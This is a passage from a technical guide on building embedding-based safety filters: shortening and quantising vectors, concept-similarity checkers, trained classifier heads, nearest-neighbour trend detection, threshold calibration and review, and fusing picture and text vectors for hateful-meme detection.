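Models also differ in the vector lengths they support. Shanbhogue and colleagues optimised Gemini Embedding 2 for 768, 1,536 and the full 3,072 dimensions. They don't list 256 as a supported size, so a team wanting vectors that short would have to test them first.

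### How much a shorter vector loses

Zhou and colleagues shortened the vectors of their two-billion-parameter model from 2,048 numbers to as few as 64. At 256 numbers, the model kept 98.7% of its benchmark score on both images and video. At 512, it kept 99.2% on images and 98.8% on video. Classification scores fell least and search scores fell most, especially at 64 and 128 numbers.

Pictures of documents lost more than photographs or video, perhaps because they contain so much text. In *M3DR* (2025), cutting a model's vectors to 768 numbers also lowered its score for finding document pages across languages, from 77.3 to 73.2 out of 100. A platform that screens screenshots, leaflets or price lists should probably keep more dimensions than one that mostly screens photographs.

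Text models show the same difference between classification and search. The table gives the latest KaLM model's scores, out of 100, on 56 English tasks.

| Numbers kept | All tasks | Classification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 69.3 | 88.3 | 55.0 |
| 256 | 68.8 | 88.3 | 53.5 |
| 64 | 66.4 | 87.9 | 46.6 |

This model was also trained to match a larger model's similarity scores. Applying this second loss at every embedding length, rather than only to the full vector, reduced the average drop at 64 dimensions from 5.8% to 4.2%.

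Ponel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a text model with 1,024 dimensions. At 64 dimensions, it kept 87% of its classification score but only 67% of its search score. They explain that a search system has to put many candidates in the right order, so a small change in similarity can swap two results, while a classifier only has to put each item on the correct side of a boundary. Unlike search, the classification tests also train a new logistic regression on the shortened vectors, which can partly make up for the lost dimensions.

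The same reasoning should apply to safety filters. A trained head can probably work with short vectors, as long as the operator retrains it on them. Keeping the first 256 weights of an old head wouldn't work, because the missing terms would change every score. A filter that flags uploads by their similarity to stored examples, like TikTok's system for new trends, works like a search system, so shortening its vectors requires more caution.

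Ponel's team also tested how far a vector can shrink before the loss is statistically detectable. Halving it once usually made no detectable difference, but halving it twice always did. The shorter vectors ranked lower on average at every step, including the first halving.

### Storage and rounding

The storage a collection needs is the number of items times the number of dimensions times the bytes per number. Each number usually takes four bytes. Quantisation rounds the numbers so that each takes less space, such as one byte or a single bit that records only whether the number is positive. The table gives the storage for a billion items, in terabytes.

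| Dimensions | Four bytes per number | One byte | One bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 12.3 | 3.1 | 0.38 |
| 768 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Shortening the vectors saves storage but very little computing, because the encoder still has to process the whole item. A filter that scores each upload once and then deletes the vector therefore gains almost nothing. Shortening helps a platform that keeps its vectors so that it can apply new policies to old posts. Such a platform could also keep the full vectors on cheap disks and put only the short ones in its search index.

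Ponel and colleagues combined the two methods on the 1,024-dimensional model. Cutting the vector to 128 numbers and rounding each to one byte kept 94.4% of the average score with a thirty-second of the storage. Rounding each number to one bit lowered the average score by 17%, even with all 1,024 numbers kept.

Rounding each number in a vector to one byte hurt classification more than any other task. At full length, the rounded vectors kept 96% of the model's classification score and all of its search score. Even so, rounding can be better than shortening the vector. At 256 bytes per vector, 256 one-byte numbers kept 92% of the classification score, while 64 four-byte numbers kept 87%. At 1,024 bytes, one-byte numbers kept 96% and four-byte numbers kept 97%.

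Some of the loss in classification performance may come from a change of scale rather than from rounding. The one-byte numbers run from −128 to 127, so the usual regularisation penalty is far weaker than it is on unit vectors. The team also set each dimension's range from whichever embeddings it was converting, so training and test items may have ended up on slightly different scales. An operator can avoid both problems by fixing the ranges once and converting the numbers back to their original scale before passing them to the head.

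### What a single vector can't represent

However well an encoder is trained, the number of dimensions limits what a search system can do with its vectors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of *n* items. They require that, for every possible group of *k* items, some query ranks exactly that group first, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest cosine in the group and the highest outside it. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible groups, then

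C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)<sup>*d*</sup>, so *d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is a packing argument. The gap forces the query vectors for any two groups to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)<sup>*d*</sup> times the volume of each small one, so there can be at most that many groups. For a million items and a gap of 0.2, the minimum is 12 dimensions for groups of two, 425 for groups of 100, and 3,296 for groups of 1,000, which is more than Gemini Embedding 2 has.

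Real embedding models perform far worse than their number of dimensions allows. In one test, models searched 50,000 short descriptions of what people like to answer questions such as who likes apples. Each question had two correct answers, and the models struggled to get even 20% of the correct answers into their top 100 results. A version with only 46 descriptions was still too hard for them, even though vectors fitted directly to the answers needed only 12 dimensions, so the number of dimensions can't be the only problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when it read all 46 descriptions together with the questions.

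A safety head has an easier task, because fifty policies pick out only fifty groups of items, not every possible group. In principle, an encoder with fifty dimensions could give each policy its own axis. The theorem therefore sets no useful minimum for a fixed set of trained heads. It matters more for a filter that lets moderators type any rule as a search query, including combinations and exceptions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for some families of relevance patterns, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the size of the pattern. Using several vectors per item can avoid this limit but takes more storage.

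### Rare and subtle harms

A high average score can hide a serious failure on one task. For images, Zhou and colleagues report that the model keeps 98.7% of its full-length score, which averages 79.6 over 36 datasets. If 35 of the datasets lost nothing and the last fell from 80 to 43, the model would still keep 98.7%. They report these figures only for groups of datasets, so readers couldn't see such a loss on a single harm-related task.

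The text benchmark MTEB includes a toxicity task, but the evidence from it is indirect. Ponel's 38 tasks don't include it. Zhao's team reports a toxicity score, 91.7, only for full-length embeddings, and their training data included about 7,800 examples from the same source as the task. The task is one of 12 in the classification average, which fell by 0.05 points when embeddings were shortened to 256 numbers and by 0.47 at 64. If the other 11 scores didn't change, the toxicity score fell by about 0.6 points at 256 numbers and nearly 6 at 64.

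The most direct evidence comes from hate speech detection. Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, embedded Lithuanian, Russian and English comments with six encoders that produce 256 to 1,024 numbers. They then reduced each vector to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. This barely changed the performance of a classifier trained on both hateful and neutral comments. Its best AUROC went from 0.887 to 0.877 in Lithuanian, 0.978 to 0.975 in Russian and 0.855 to 0.859 in English, and it never lost more than 0.012 with any encoder in any language.

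A second detector, trained only on hateful comments, lost far more performance. With one encoder, its AUROC on Russian fell from 0.869 to 0.776. This detector examines each number in the embedding separately, so the loss may come from the new axes as well as the smaller number of dimensions. Reducing dimensions may still be risky for teams that have examples of harm but no labelled harmless items.

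These results don't show that the first 64 numbers of a Matryoshka vector would work as well. The principal components were computed from the same kind of comments that the classifier had to label, while a Matryoshka encoder's order is fixed during general training. Hateful comments also made up 19% to 54% of the data, so the study provides little evidence about rare harms. Even a small drop in AUROC can matter when an operator can tolerate few false flags. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, the drop from 0.978 to 0.975 would lower recall from 70% to 67% at a false positive rate of 1%.

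None of these studies measures a harm classifier on images or audio before and after shortening the embeddings. A useful test would use one Matryoshka encoder for text, images and audio to embed the same labelled items at every supported length. At each length, researchers would train a new classifier head, retune the regularisation, and repeat the training with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. They would also reduce the full embeddings to the same lengths with principal component analysis, to separate the effect of having fewer dimensions from the effect of keeping the first ones.

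The test set should pair each harm with harmless items that resemble it, such as guns with replicas, or questions about causing an overdose with questions about treating one. The team should report recall for each category at a fixed, low false positive rate, rather than one average. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 harmless items would give about 100 false flags, enough to estimate the rate roughly. Each category also needs many harmful items. With 100, a recall of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a loss of three points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

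## Turning a vector into a safety decision

After normalisation, every item is a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the decision rule determines which parts of the sphere count as harmful. The simplest harmful region is a cap, which contains every vector whose cosine similarity to a centre *c* exceeds a threshold *t*. Developers can get the centre from the words for a harmful concept, training on labelled items, or directly from known harmful items.

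### Similarity to fixed concepts

Stable Diffusion's safety checker, released in 2022, compares each generated picture with a fixed list of concepts. It stores 17 vectors for unsafe concepts and three for concepts that call for special care. CLIP's text encoder computed these vectors in advance, and the developers chose a threshold for each one by hand, according to comments in the version of the code published by Bumblebee, a machine-learning library. In a copy of the original program, Hugging Face's *safety checker*, the decision takes four steps:

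1. CLIP's image encoder embeds the picture.
2. The program computes the picture's cosine similarity to each special-care concept and subtracts that concept's threshold. If any result is above zero, an adjustment *a* becomes 0.01. Otherwise it stays at 0.
3. The program makes the same comparison with the 17 unsafe concepts and adds *a* to each result.
4. If any of these 17 results is above zero, the program replaces the picture with a black one.

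For a picture with vector *u*, and unsafe concepts with vectors *c*<sub>*k*</sub> and thresholds *t*<sub>*k*</sub>, the checker therefore blocks the picture if

max<sub>*k*</sub> [cos(*u*, *c*<sub>*k*</sub>) − *t*<sub>*k*</sub>] + *a* > 0

Adding 0.01 to every result has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Suppose a threshold is 0.200 and a picture's similarity to that concept is 0.195. The result is −0.005, so the picture passes. If the picture also matches a special-care concept, the result becomes 0.005 and the user gets a black square. An adjustment of 0.01 can matter because CLIP's similarities between pictures and text cover a narrow range.

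Once the encoder has run, this rule needs only 20 dot products per picture. It requires no labelled training data, so a developer can add a concept by typing a phrase. Setting the threshold takes more work, because typical similarities differ from one concept to another. A single match blocks a picture, so each new concept can add false positives. Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* describes getting a black square for a harmless picture of dolphins. The developers had published the concepts' vectors but not their names, so the code didn't show which concept the picture had supposedly matched.

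Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the checker covered sexual content but not violence. In Qu and colleagues' tests, it did fairly well on sexual images, with an F1 of 0.83 on those from the web and 0.73 on AI-generated ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reported that it agreed with human labels on only 59% of 400 generated images. The prompts for those images also asked for violent, hateful and disturbing content, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the checker's narrow scope.

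### A trained head

On unit vectors, a linear head also flags a single cap of the sphere. The toy head from the gun seller's post flags an item when 20 times the sum of its two numbers exceeds 27. This is the same as requiring the item's cosine with the direction midway between "weapons" and "selling" to exceed 27/28.3 = 0.95. But training sets both the cap's centre and its boundary from labelled items, so the centre doesn't have to match any word.

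Training usually minimises binary cross-entropy. For an item with score *p* and label *y*, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the loss is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A harmful item adds 0.11 to the loss if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. With a frozen encoder and a linear head, minimizing this loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. *SSAFE* (2026) gives this as a reason such heads take little compute to train. Its linear head detects AI-generated pictures, not harmful ones, and the paper credits its results to careful selection of training data rather than a complex model.

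Hidden layers let a head mark out several separate regions or irregular ones. The head in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* takes a vector *z* that combines a picture and its text, and computes

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*W*<sub>1</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>1</sub>), *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*W*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>), *p* = σ(*w*<sub>3</sub>·*h*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>)

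where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the program also switches off random entries of *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, so that the head can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

A head can also grade severity. For each kind of harm, *LionGuard 2* (2025), a text filter for Singapore, estimates the probability that a comment is at least mildly harmful, such as a discriminatory remark, and the probability that it is severely harmful, such as hate speech. The second probability can never exceed the first. An operator could set a threshold for each, hiding comments that exceed the first and deleting those that exceed the second.

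The best-known head of this kind is LAION's detector of sexual images. *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small network that takes a CLIP vector and returns a number between 0 and 1. AutoKeras, a program that tries several network designs and keeps the best, chose the network's structure. A copy of a training script, Hugging Face's *nsfw clip*, makes ten passes over the data and holds back 10% for validation. People hadn't checked all of the training labels, so Schuhmann warns against using them as a test and provides a separate set labelled by hand. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* still offers the detector for filtering image collections.

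Q16, another classifier built on CLIP, combines the two approaches. It compares each picture with two text vectors, one for acceptable content and one for objectionable content, both tuned on labelled pictures. Choosing the closer vector is equivalent to using a linear head whose weights are the difference between the two. Both vectors come from the text side of the modality gap, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the gap.

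### Heads compared with larger moderators

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares published CLIP classifiers with guard models, including its own eight-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of images each system classified correctly in each of three collections.

| System | Type | Sexual | Weapons | Violence | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | Head on CLIP | 85.2 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.10 |
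| MultiHeaded | Heads on CLIP | 82.5 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 0.12 |
| Q16 | Tuned text vectors on CLIP | 6.5 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 88.9 | 25.8 | 54.3 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 93.2 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 5.01 |
| SafeVision, labels only | Guard model | 96.9 | 96.8 | 87.7 | 0.07 |

The two trained heads do reasonably well on sexual images and badly on the other categories. This is partly because LAION built its detector for sexual images and neither head has a category for weapons. MultiHeaded does cover violence, but it still classified fewer than half of the violent images correctly. On sexual images, the LAION detector is less than four points behind Llama Guard 3 but almost 12 behind SafeVision. The test seems to have counted only harmful images, because some scores are zero and a system that flags nothing would still get credit for harmless images. If so, these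 figures measure recall, and we can't tell how many harmless images each system would flag.

The timings are also hard to interpret. Q16 and the LAION detector both run on CLIP, yet Q16 took almost six times as long. Xu and colleagues had optimised their own model for speed, so the timings probably depend as much on the software as on the computation each design needs.

Qu and colleagues report F1 scores, which fall with wrong flags as well as missed items. On sexual images, GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.85, the Stable Diffusion checker 0.79, MultiHeaded 0.76 and the LAION detector 0.74. Surprisingly, the Stable Diffusion checker's concept list did better than both trained heads, but each result depends on the threshold that the developers happened to choose. On violence, GPT-4V led MultiHeaded by much more, 0.74 to 0.43. On hateful images, Q16 did best, with 0.53 against GPT-4V's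 0.42.

Training data explains some of these results. Qu's group had trained MultiHeaded only on AI-generated pictures, and it scored 0.82 on generated sexual images but 0.69 on real ones. The LAION detector, trained on web images, scored higher on real sexual images (0.78) than on generated ones (0.68). In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a CLIP classifier that appears to be MultiHeaded agreed with human labels on 73.5% of the 400 generated images, while a commercial moderation service agreed on 89.2%.

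Larger models aren't reliably good at this either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that guard models' F1 scores on one set of harmful images ranged from 0.5 to 70.9 out of 100. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) gave general models a written policy and asked whether each image broke it. GPT-4o caught only 46% of the unsafe images in an existing collection.

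These studies mostly tested the CLIP heads as published, so they don't show how well a new head would do if it were trained on a current encoder's embeddings with the same labels as a guard model. The closest thing to a fair comparison is a pilot test on text, using 31,000 sentences in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. *LionGuard 2* matched a fine-tuned guard model with eight billion parameters, though its trainable part has only 0.85 million and takes up 3.2 megabytes. An operator with good labels should therefore try a head before paying for a larger model, particularly for harms that are visible in a single picture.

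Cost still matters at scale, although prices have fallen. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 images with GPT-4V, which took 50 minutes. At that rate, a million images would cost about $20,000. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that ByteDance's own video model costs $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour rule uses known harmful items as the centres. TikTok's retrieval system, which Liang and colleagues presented in July 2025, calls them seeds. A new video's score is its highest cosine similarity to any seed *s*<sub>*j*</sub>:

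score(*u*) = max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(*u*, *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

The system finds seeds for a new trend in three ways. A clustering program finds dense groups of similar videos, moderators upload clear examples, and the system picks out seeds whose past matches were usually correct. Different similarity thresholds trigger different actions, such as restricting a video or sending it to a reviewer. A feedback loop measures the share of top matches that are truly harmful (the precision) and adjusts the seeds and thresholds.

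The team tested the system offline on 25 trends with 200 to 20,000 videos each, using a random 5% of each trend as seeds. The conventional classifier had not seen these trends in training.

| System | AUROC | Precision averaged over recall levels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Retrieval, pictures only | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Retrieval, pictures and text | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

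More seeds helped until they made up about 10% of a trend. In live use, adding retrieval increased moderation actions by 10.3% without a significant change in the other main measures, and cut the operating cost of handling trends by over 80%. In three trends that the team checked by hand, retrieval found 478 of the 486 violating videos, while the classifier found seven. The paper doesn't explain how the team arrived at the total of 486. If it includes only videos that a system or moderator had already detected, the true recall is lower.

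The comparison shows that a few examples of a trend are far more useful than none, but it does not show that nearest neighbours beat a trained head given the same examples. For a trend with 20,000 videos, using five per cent as seeds takes 1,000 videos, which nobody has on the first day. The system avoids retraining only because TikTok had already trained the encoder on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, for 20 days on 32 graphics processors.

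A harmless video that closely resembles a seed gets a high score, and the rule has no examples of harmless content to correct this. Helbling and colleagues made 1,510 such look-alikes by editing unsafe images just enough to make them safe, for instance by removing a weapon. In CLIP, the edited images were on average closer to their originals than the most similar safe images in the existing collection were. False positives also add up across seeds. If each of 1,000 seeds wrongly matched one harmless video in 100,000, and the errors didn't overlap, the system would flag 1% of harmless videos.

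Helbling and colleagues trained linear heads on 2 to 32 examples per class, using vectors from CLIP and three other image encoders. Adding the edited safe look-alikes to the training set improved both F1 and AUROC. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, also uses a head for new trends in its later system. Yang and colleagues train it on fewer than 50 examples, using vectors that the platform has already stored. In a simulation with a trend of dangerous behaviour in schools, recall was 87% at 65% precision, up from 57% without the vectors from their new video model. They didn't compare the head with retrieval.

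Retrieval is therefore probably the better choice in the first hours of a trend, when the operator has a handful of harmful examples and no harmless look-alikes. A trained head becomes more attractive as reviewers label more examples of both kinds.

### Choosing a threshold

All three rules produce a number that the operator must compare with a threshold, and the rarity of harmful content makes that choice difficult. Suppose a million uploads include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 harmful items and 9,990 harmless ones, about 10,900 in total, so only 8.7% of the flagged items are harmful. In general, if a share π of uploads is harmful,

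precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. The table shows the trade-off for this filter, assuming the totals before the sigmoid are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless items.

| False positive rate | Recall | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
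| 5% | 99% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 811 | 999 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The filter has an AUROC of 0.998 in every row. An operator who wants nearly nine in ten flags to be correct still has to miss 40% of the harmful items.

A balanced test can therefore greatly overstate a classifier's precision on real uploads. On Helbling and colleagues' pairs, half of which are unsafe, GPT-4o had a precision of 75% and a recall of 39%, which implies a false positive rate of 13%. With one harmful item in 1,000, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.3%. Ordinary uploads are easier to classify than deliberately similar pairs, so the real precision would be higher, but still far below 75%. TikTok's offline test may also overstate precision, because harmless videos outnumbered harmful ones by at most 50 to 1.

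The right threshold also depends on what each error costs. If a score *p* is a true probability, flagging an item makes sense when the expected harm of missing it exceeds the expected harm of a wrong flag, which means when

*p* > cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful item is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold should be 1/21, or about 0.05. Wrongly removing a post does more damage than wrongly sending it to a reviewer, so automatic removal needs a higher threshold.

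Each policy needs its own threshold, and errors accumulate across policies. If 50 heads each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, almost 5% of harmless posts will trigger at least one head. Yang and colleagues report this problem in ByteDance's earlier system, which ran many scoring models, search components and rules in parallel. Precision suffered, and the thresholds were hard to calibrate together. The new system gives each policy its own head on a common vector, then passes any content that exceeds a head's threshold to a single model, which makes the decision.

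### Calibrating each modality

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and scores straight from training rarely are. One reason is that training sets usually contain far more harmful items than real traffic does. If half of the training items are harmful but only one upload in 1,000 is, every total before the sigmoid is too high by

log(0.5/0.5) − log(0.001/0.999) = 6.9

A score of 0.95 then corresponds to a real probability of harm of about 2%, and an item needs a score of 0.999 to reach 50%. This correction assumes that harmful uploads resemble the harmful items in the training set and that harmless uploads resemble the harmless ones.

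A shared head needs a separate correction for each modality *m*. If *s* is the total before the sigmoid, the calibrated probability is

*p* = σ(α<sub>*m*</sub>*s* + β<sub>*m*</sub>)

Developers fit the offset β<sub>*m*</sub> and the multiplier α<sub>*m*</sub> on labelled items of that modality. The offset corrects for the modality gap and for how common harm is in that modality, while the multiplier corrects for differences in spread. Suppose totals run from −4 to +4 for text but only from −1 to +1 for speech, even though the head ranks items equally well in both. Without the multiplier, a threshold of +2 would never flag a voice message.

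Once the scores are calibrated, the operator has to decide whether to use the same error rates or the same probability threshold for every medium. Suppose 1% of voice messages are harmful but only 0.1% of pictures are. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% for both, 49% of flagged voice messages would be harmful, compared with 8.7% of flagged pictures. A single probability threshold requires the same probability of harm before flagging either, but then harmless voice messages are more likely to be flagged than harmless pictures. If a false positive is equally harmful in both media, and so is a missed item, the single threshold minimizes the total harm from errors.

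Many teams won't have enough harmful recordings to fit these numbers. They can still control false positives without any labels, because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. If they set the threshold to flag 1% of voice messages, the false positive rate will be close to or below 1%, but they won't know the recall. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), which tests linear classifiers on models' hidden layers, treats thresholds set from the harmless items in the test data as a best case. It concludes that a working monitor needs labels that match the policy in force.

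### Human review and second checks

Many operators use two thresholds. The system acts automatically on items that score above the higher one, sends those between the two to reviewers, and lets the rest through. The lower threshold depends on how many reviewers are available. With 100 million uploads a day, the example filter would flag about 1.1 million. Spending one minute on each would take roughly 2,300 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

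A second model can reduce that number. Suppose it checks the 10,940 flagged items with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It keeps about 900 harmful items and 500 harmless ones, which raises precision from 8.7% to 64%. Overall recall falls to 90%, because both models have to flag an item. This calculation assumes that the two models make independent errors, and the gain is smaller if they make the same mistakes.

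*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at TikTok. Retrieval with seed videos filters out 97.5% of the traffic, and a language model with about seven billion parameters examines the rest. The model answers yes or no, and the program converts the strengths of the two answers, ℓ<sub>yes</sub> and ℓ<sub>no</sub>, to a score of σ(ℓ<sub>yes</sub> − ℓ<sub>no</sub>). The operator can adjust the threshold on this score as with any other head. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, moderation actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. The system used 1.5% of the computing needed to run the language model on every video.

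The team's offline test used 50,000 videos that retrieval had passed on, so its scores don't reflect anything retrieval missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that risk. The same problem affects any system that learns from reviewers' decisions, because reviewers see mostly flagged items. Their decisions show how precise the filter is but not how much it misses.

Checking random unflagged items is a very inefficient way to fill this gap. In the example, the filter lets through 50 harmful items among 989,060, so a reviewer would have to check almost 200,000 to find ten. Checking a larger share of the items just below the threshold and a smaller share of those with low scores is more practical. The operator can then give proportionally more weight to findings from the group sampled at the lower rate. User reports help find harmful items with very low scores, which this sampling would probably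 miss.

### Replacing the encoder

A similarity threshold is specific to the encoder it was set for. Suppose harmless pictures have an average similarity of 0.20 to a harmful concept, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the similarities are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.25 flags 0.6% of them. With a new encoder whose average is 0.22 and standard deviation 0.03, the same threshold flags 16%. Even if the new encoder separates harmful from harmless pictures better, keeping the old threshold could overwhelm reviewers with false positives.

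The operator also has to replace whatever the old encoder produced. For a concept list, the operator embeds the phrases again with the new text encoder. For nearest neighbours, the operator embeds every seed again, which requires access to the original videos. A trained head has to be retrained because its weights correspond to the old encoder's dimensions. Schuhmann provides separate detectors for CLIP models with 768 and 512 numbers per vector, and nousr (2023) published another for a version with 1,024.

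If a new encoder produces vectors of the same length as the old one, the old head would accept them without an error, but its scores would be meaningless. Stored statistics can cause the same problem. NVIDIA's version of the LAION detector standardises each input with a precomputed mean and variance that describe the original encoder's vectors.

After retraining the head, the operator should recalibrate the scores for every modality, because a new encoder can change the modality gap and the spread of scores. The operator could then run both systems on the same uploads for a few days, with only the old one taking action, to see how many more items the new one flags. Reviewers could focus on the items where the two disagree.

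## Posts that combine pictures and words

The decision rules described so far score one vector at a time, but many posts contain both a picture and words. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but a meme that combines them is an insult. Memes can attack a religious or ethnic group in the same way. Users can also split a harmful request to an AI model between a picture and a question.

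### The Hateful Memes benchmark

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) at Facebook built a test for detecting hate speech in memes that combine pictures and words. They define hate speech as an attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. They began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After they removed duplicates and memes with slurs or other violations such as nudity, about 46,000 memes remained. Annotators rebuilt memes from this set using stock photographs that kept the original meaning, and a different group rated how hateful the new versions were. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes.

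For each hateful meme, the annotators also looked for benign confounders, which are versions of the meme with the picture or the text changed just enough to make it harmless. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses, or change the text to "skunks have a very particular smell". A filter that has learned to flag every skunk, or every remark about smell, will wrongly flag at least one of these. In the development and test sets, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and text are combined, and 10% are hateful because of one part alone, nearly always the text. Another 40% are confounders, and the last 10% are other harmless memes.

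In 2020, the best model that used only pictures had an AUROC of 0.58 on a test set of memes, and a text model had 0.69. The best model that combined pictures and text reached 0.75 and classified 69% of memes correctly, while trained annotators got 84.7% right.

*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that most of the hateful memes became harmless confounders when their text was replaced with a description of the picture. Because descriptive captions are therefore usually harmless, a model can improve its score by detecting them, even if it cannot interpret the insults.

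### Why adding two vectors isn't enough

The simplest way to score a whole meme is to average its two vectors and apply a linear head. If *u* is the picture's vector and *v* is the caption's, the total before the sigmoid is

*w*·(*u* + *v*)/2 + *b* = ½ *w*·*u* + ½ *w*·*v* + *b*

The picture and the caption each add an amount to the total that doesn't depend on the other. An example extended from another of Kiela and colleagues' illustrations shows why this can fail. It pairs a picture of either a lone tumbleweed or a crowd with one of two captions, which gives four cases.

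| Picture | "Look how many people love you" | "Look how many people hate you" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | Mean | Harmless |
| Crowd | Harmless | Mean |

Together, the two mean memes contain one tumbleweed, one crowd and one of each caption. So do the two harmless ones, so both pairs have the same total score. If both mean memes score above the threshold, at least one harmless meme must as well. The head can classify at most three of the four correctly, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever its weights. Increasing the tumbleweed's contribution to the score, for example, raises one mean meme and one harmless meme by the same amount.

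The sigmoid can't help, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Normalising the average again would divide each part's contribution to the score by a length that depends on both parts, but training the head can't change which combinations that favours.

Adding votes works if only one of the four combinations is harmful. Suppose the skunk with the compliment is an insult, and the memes with roses or a plain fact about skunks are all harmless. The head can give the skunk and the compliment one vote each, and flag any meme with more than 1.5 votes. Adding votes fails when the same picture has to count towards harm with one caption and against it with another. An additive filter can therefore score well above chance on Hateful Memes, even though the benchmark is meant to test combinations.

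Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, offer a way to check whether a trained model benefits from combinations. They score every picture in a test set with every caption, then replace each meme's score with

(its picture's average over all captions) + (its caption's average over all pictures) − (the overall average)

If the model is just as accurate with these additive scores, interactions weren't improving its accuracy. A perfect model would give a score of 1 to the mean memes in the table and 0 to the harmless ones. Every average would then be 0.5, and all four memes would get an additive score of 0.5.

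### Fusion methods

Concatenating the two vectors, or placing them end to end, doesn't solve the problem if a linear head follows, because the head still scores the picture and the words separately and adds the results. The pipeline needs a step that depends on both parts at once. Suppose *p* is +1 for the tumbleweed and −1 for the crowd, and *c* is +1 for "love" and −1 for "hate". The meme is mean when *p* and *c* have the same sign, so the product *pc* is +1 for both mean memes and −1 for both harmless ones. A linear head can separate the mean memes from the harmless ones using *pc* alone.

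A hidden layer after concatenation can do the same. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero,

ReLU(*p* + *c*) + ReLU(−*p* − *c*)

equals 2 for the mean memes and 0 for the others. The network has to learn this from examples, though, whereas a product supplies the interaction directly.

*Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) compared these methods using the same frozen CLIP encoders, with trained projectors that turned the image and the text into 1,024 numbers each. With one layer between the fused vector and the output, concatenation had a test AUROC of 0.799, while multiplying the two vectors entry by entry had 0.855. More layers raised concatenation to 0.838 at best and the product to 0.858. Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other gave over a million features and needed 1.1 billion trainable parameters instead of about three million, but scored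 only 0.851.

The entry-by-entry product was no better than concatenation on a collection of propaganda memes. Part of its lead on Hateful Memes may come from the descriptive captions, because the product measures how well a caption fits its picture. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* gives its classifier head both vectors, their difference, their product and their cosine similarity. It reports an AUROC of 0.99, but on a different dataset, so the result can't be compared with those above.

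Joint encoding combines the words and picture before pooling. In models that accept mixed input, such as Gemini Embedding 2, attention can connect the words "how many people" with a picture of an empty landscape. The vector for the whole post can then already represent how the words and picture interact, and a linear head may be enough to classify it.

A compromise is to keep CLIP frozen but use its vectors for individual words and patches of the picture. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, argue that a vector for the whole picture can miss the small symbol or gesture that decides a meme's meaning. Their system matches words to patches, leaves irrelevant ones unmatched, and combines the result with the usual vectors for the whole picture and the whole text. On a new collection of memes that depend on such details, the system had an AUROC of 0.94 for harm but only 0.78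 for hate.

### UniSafe

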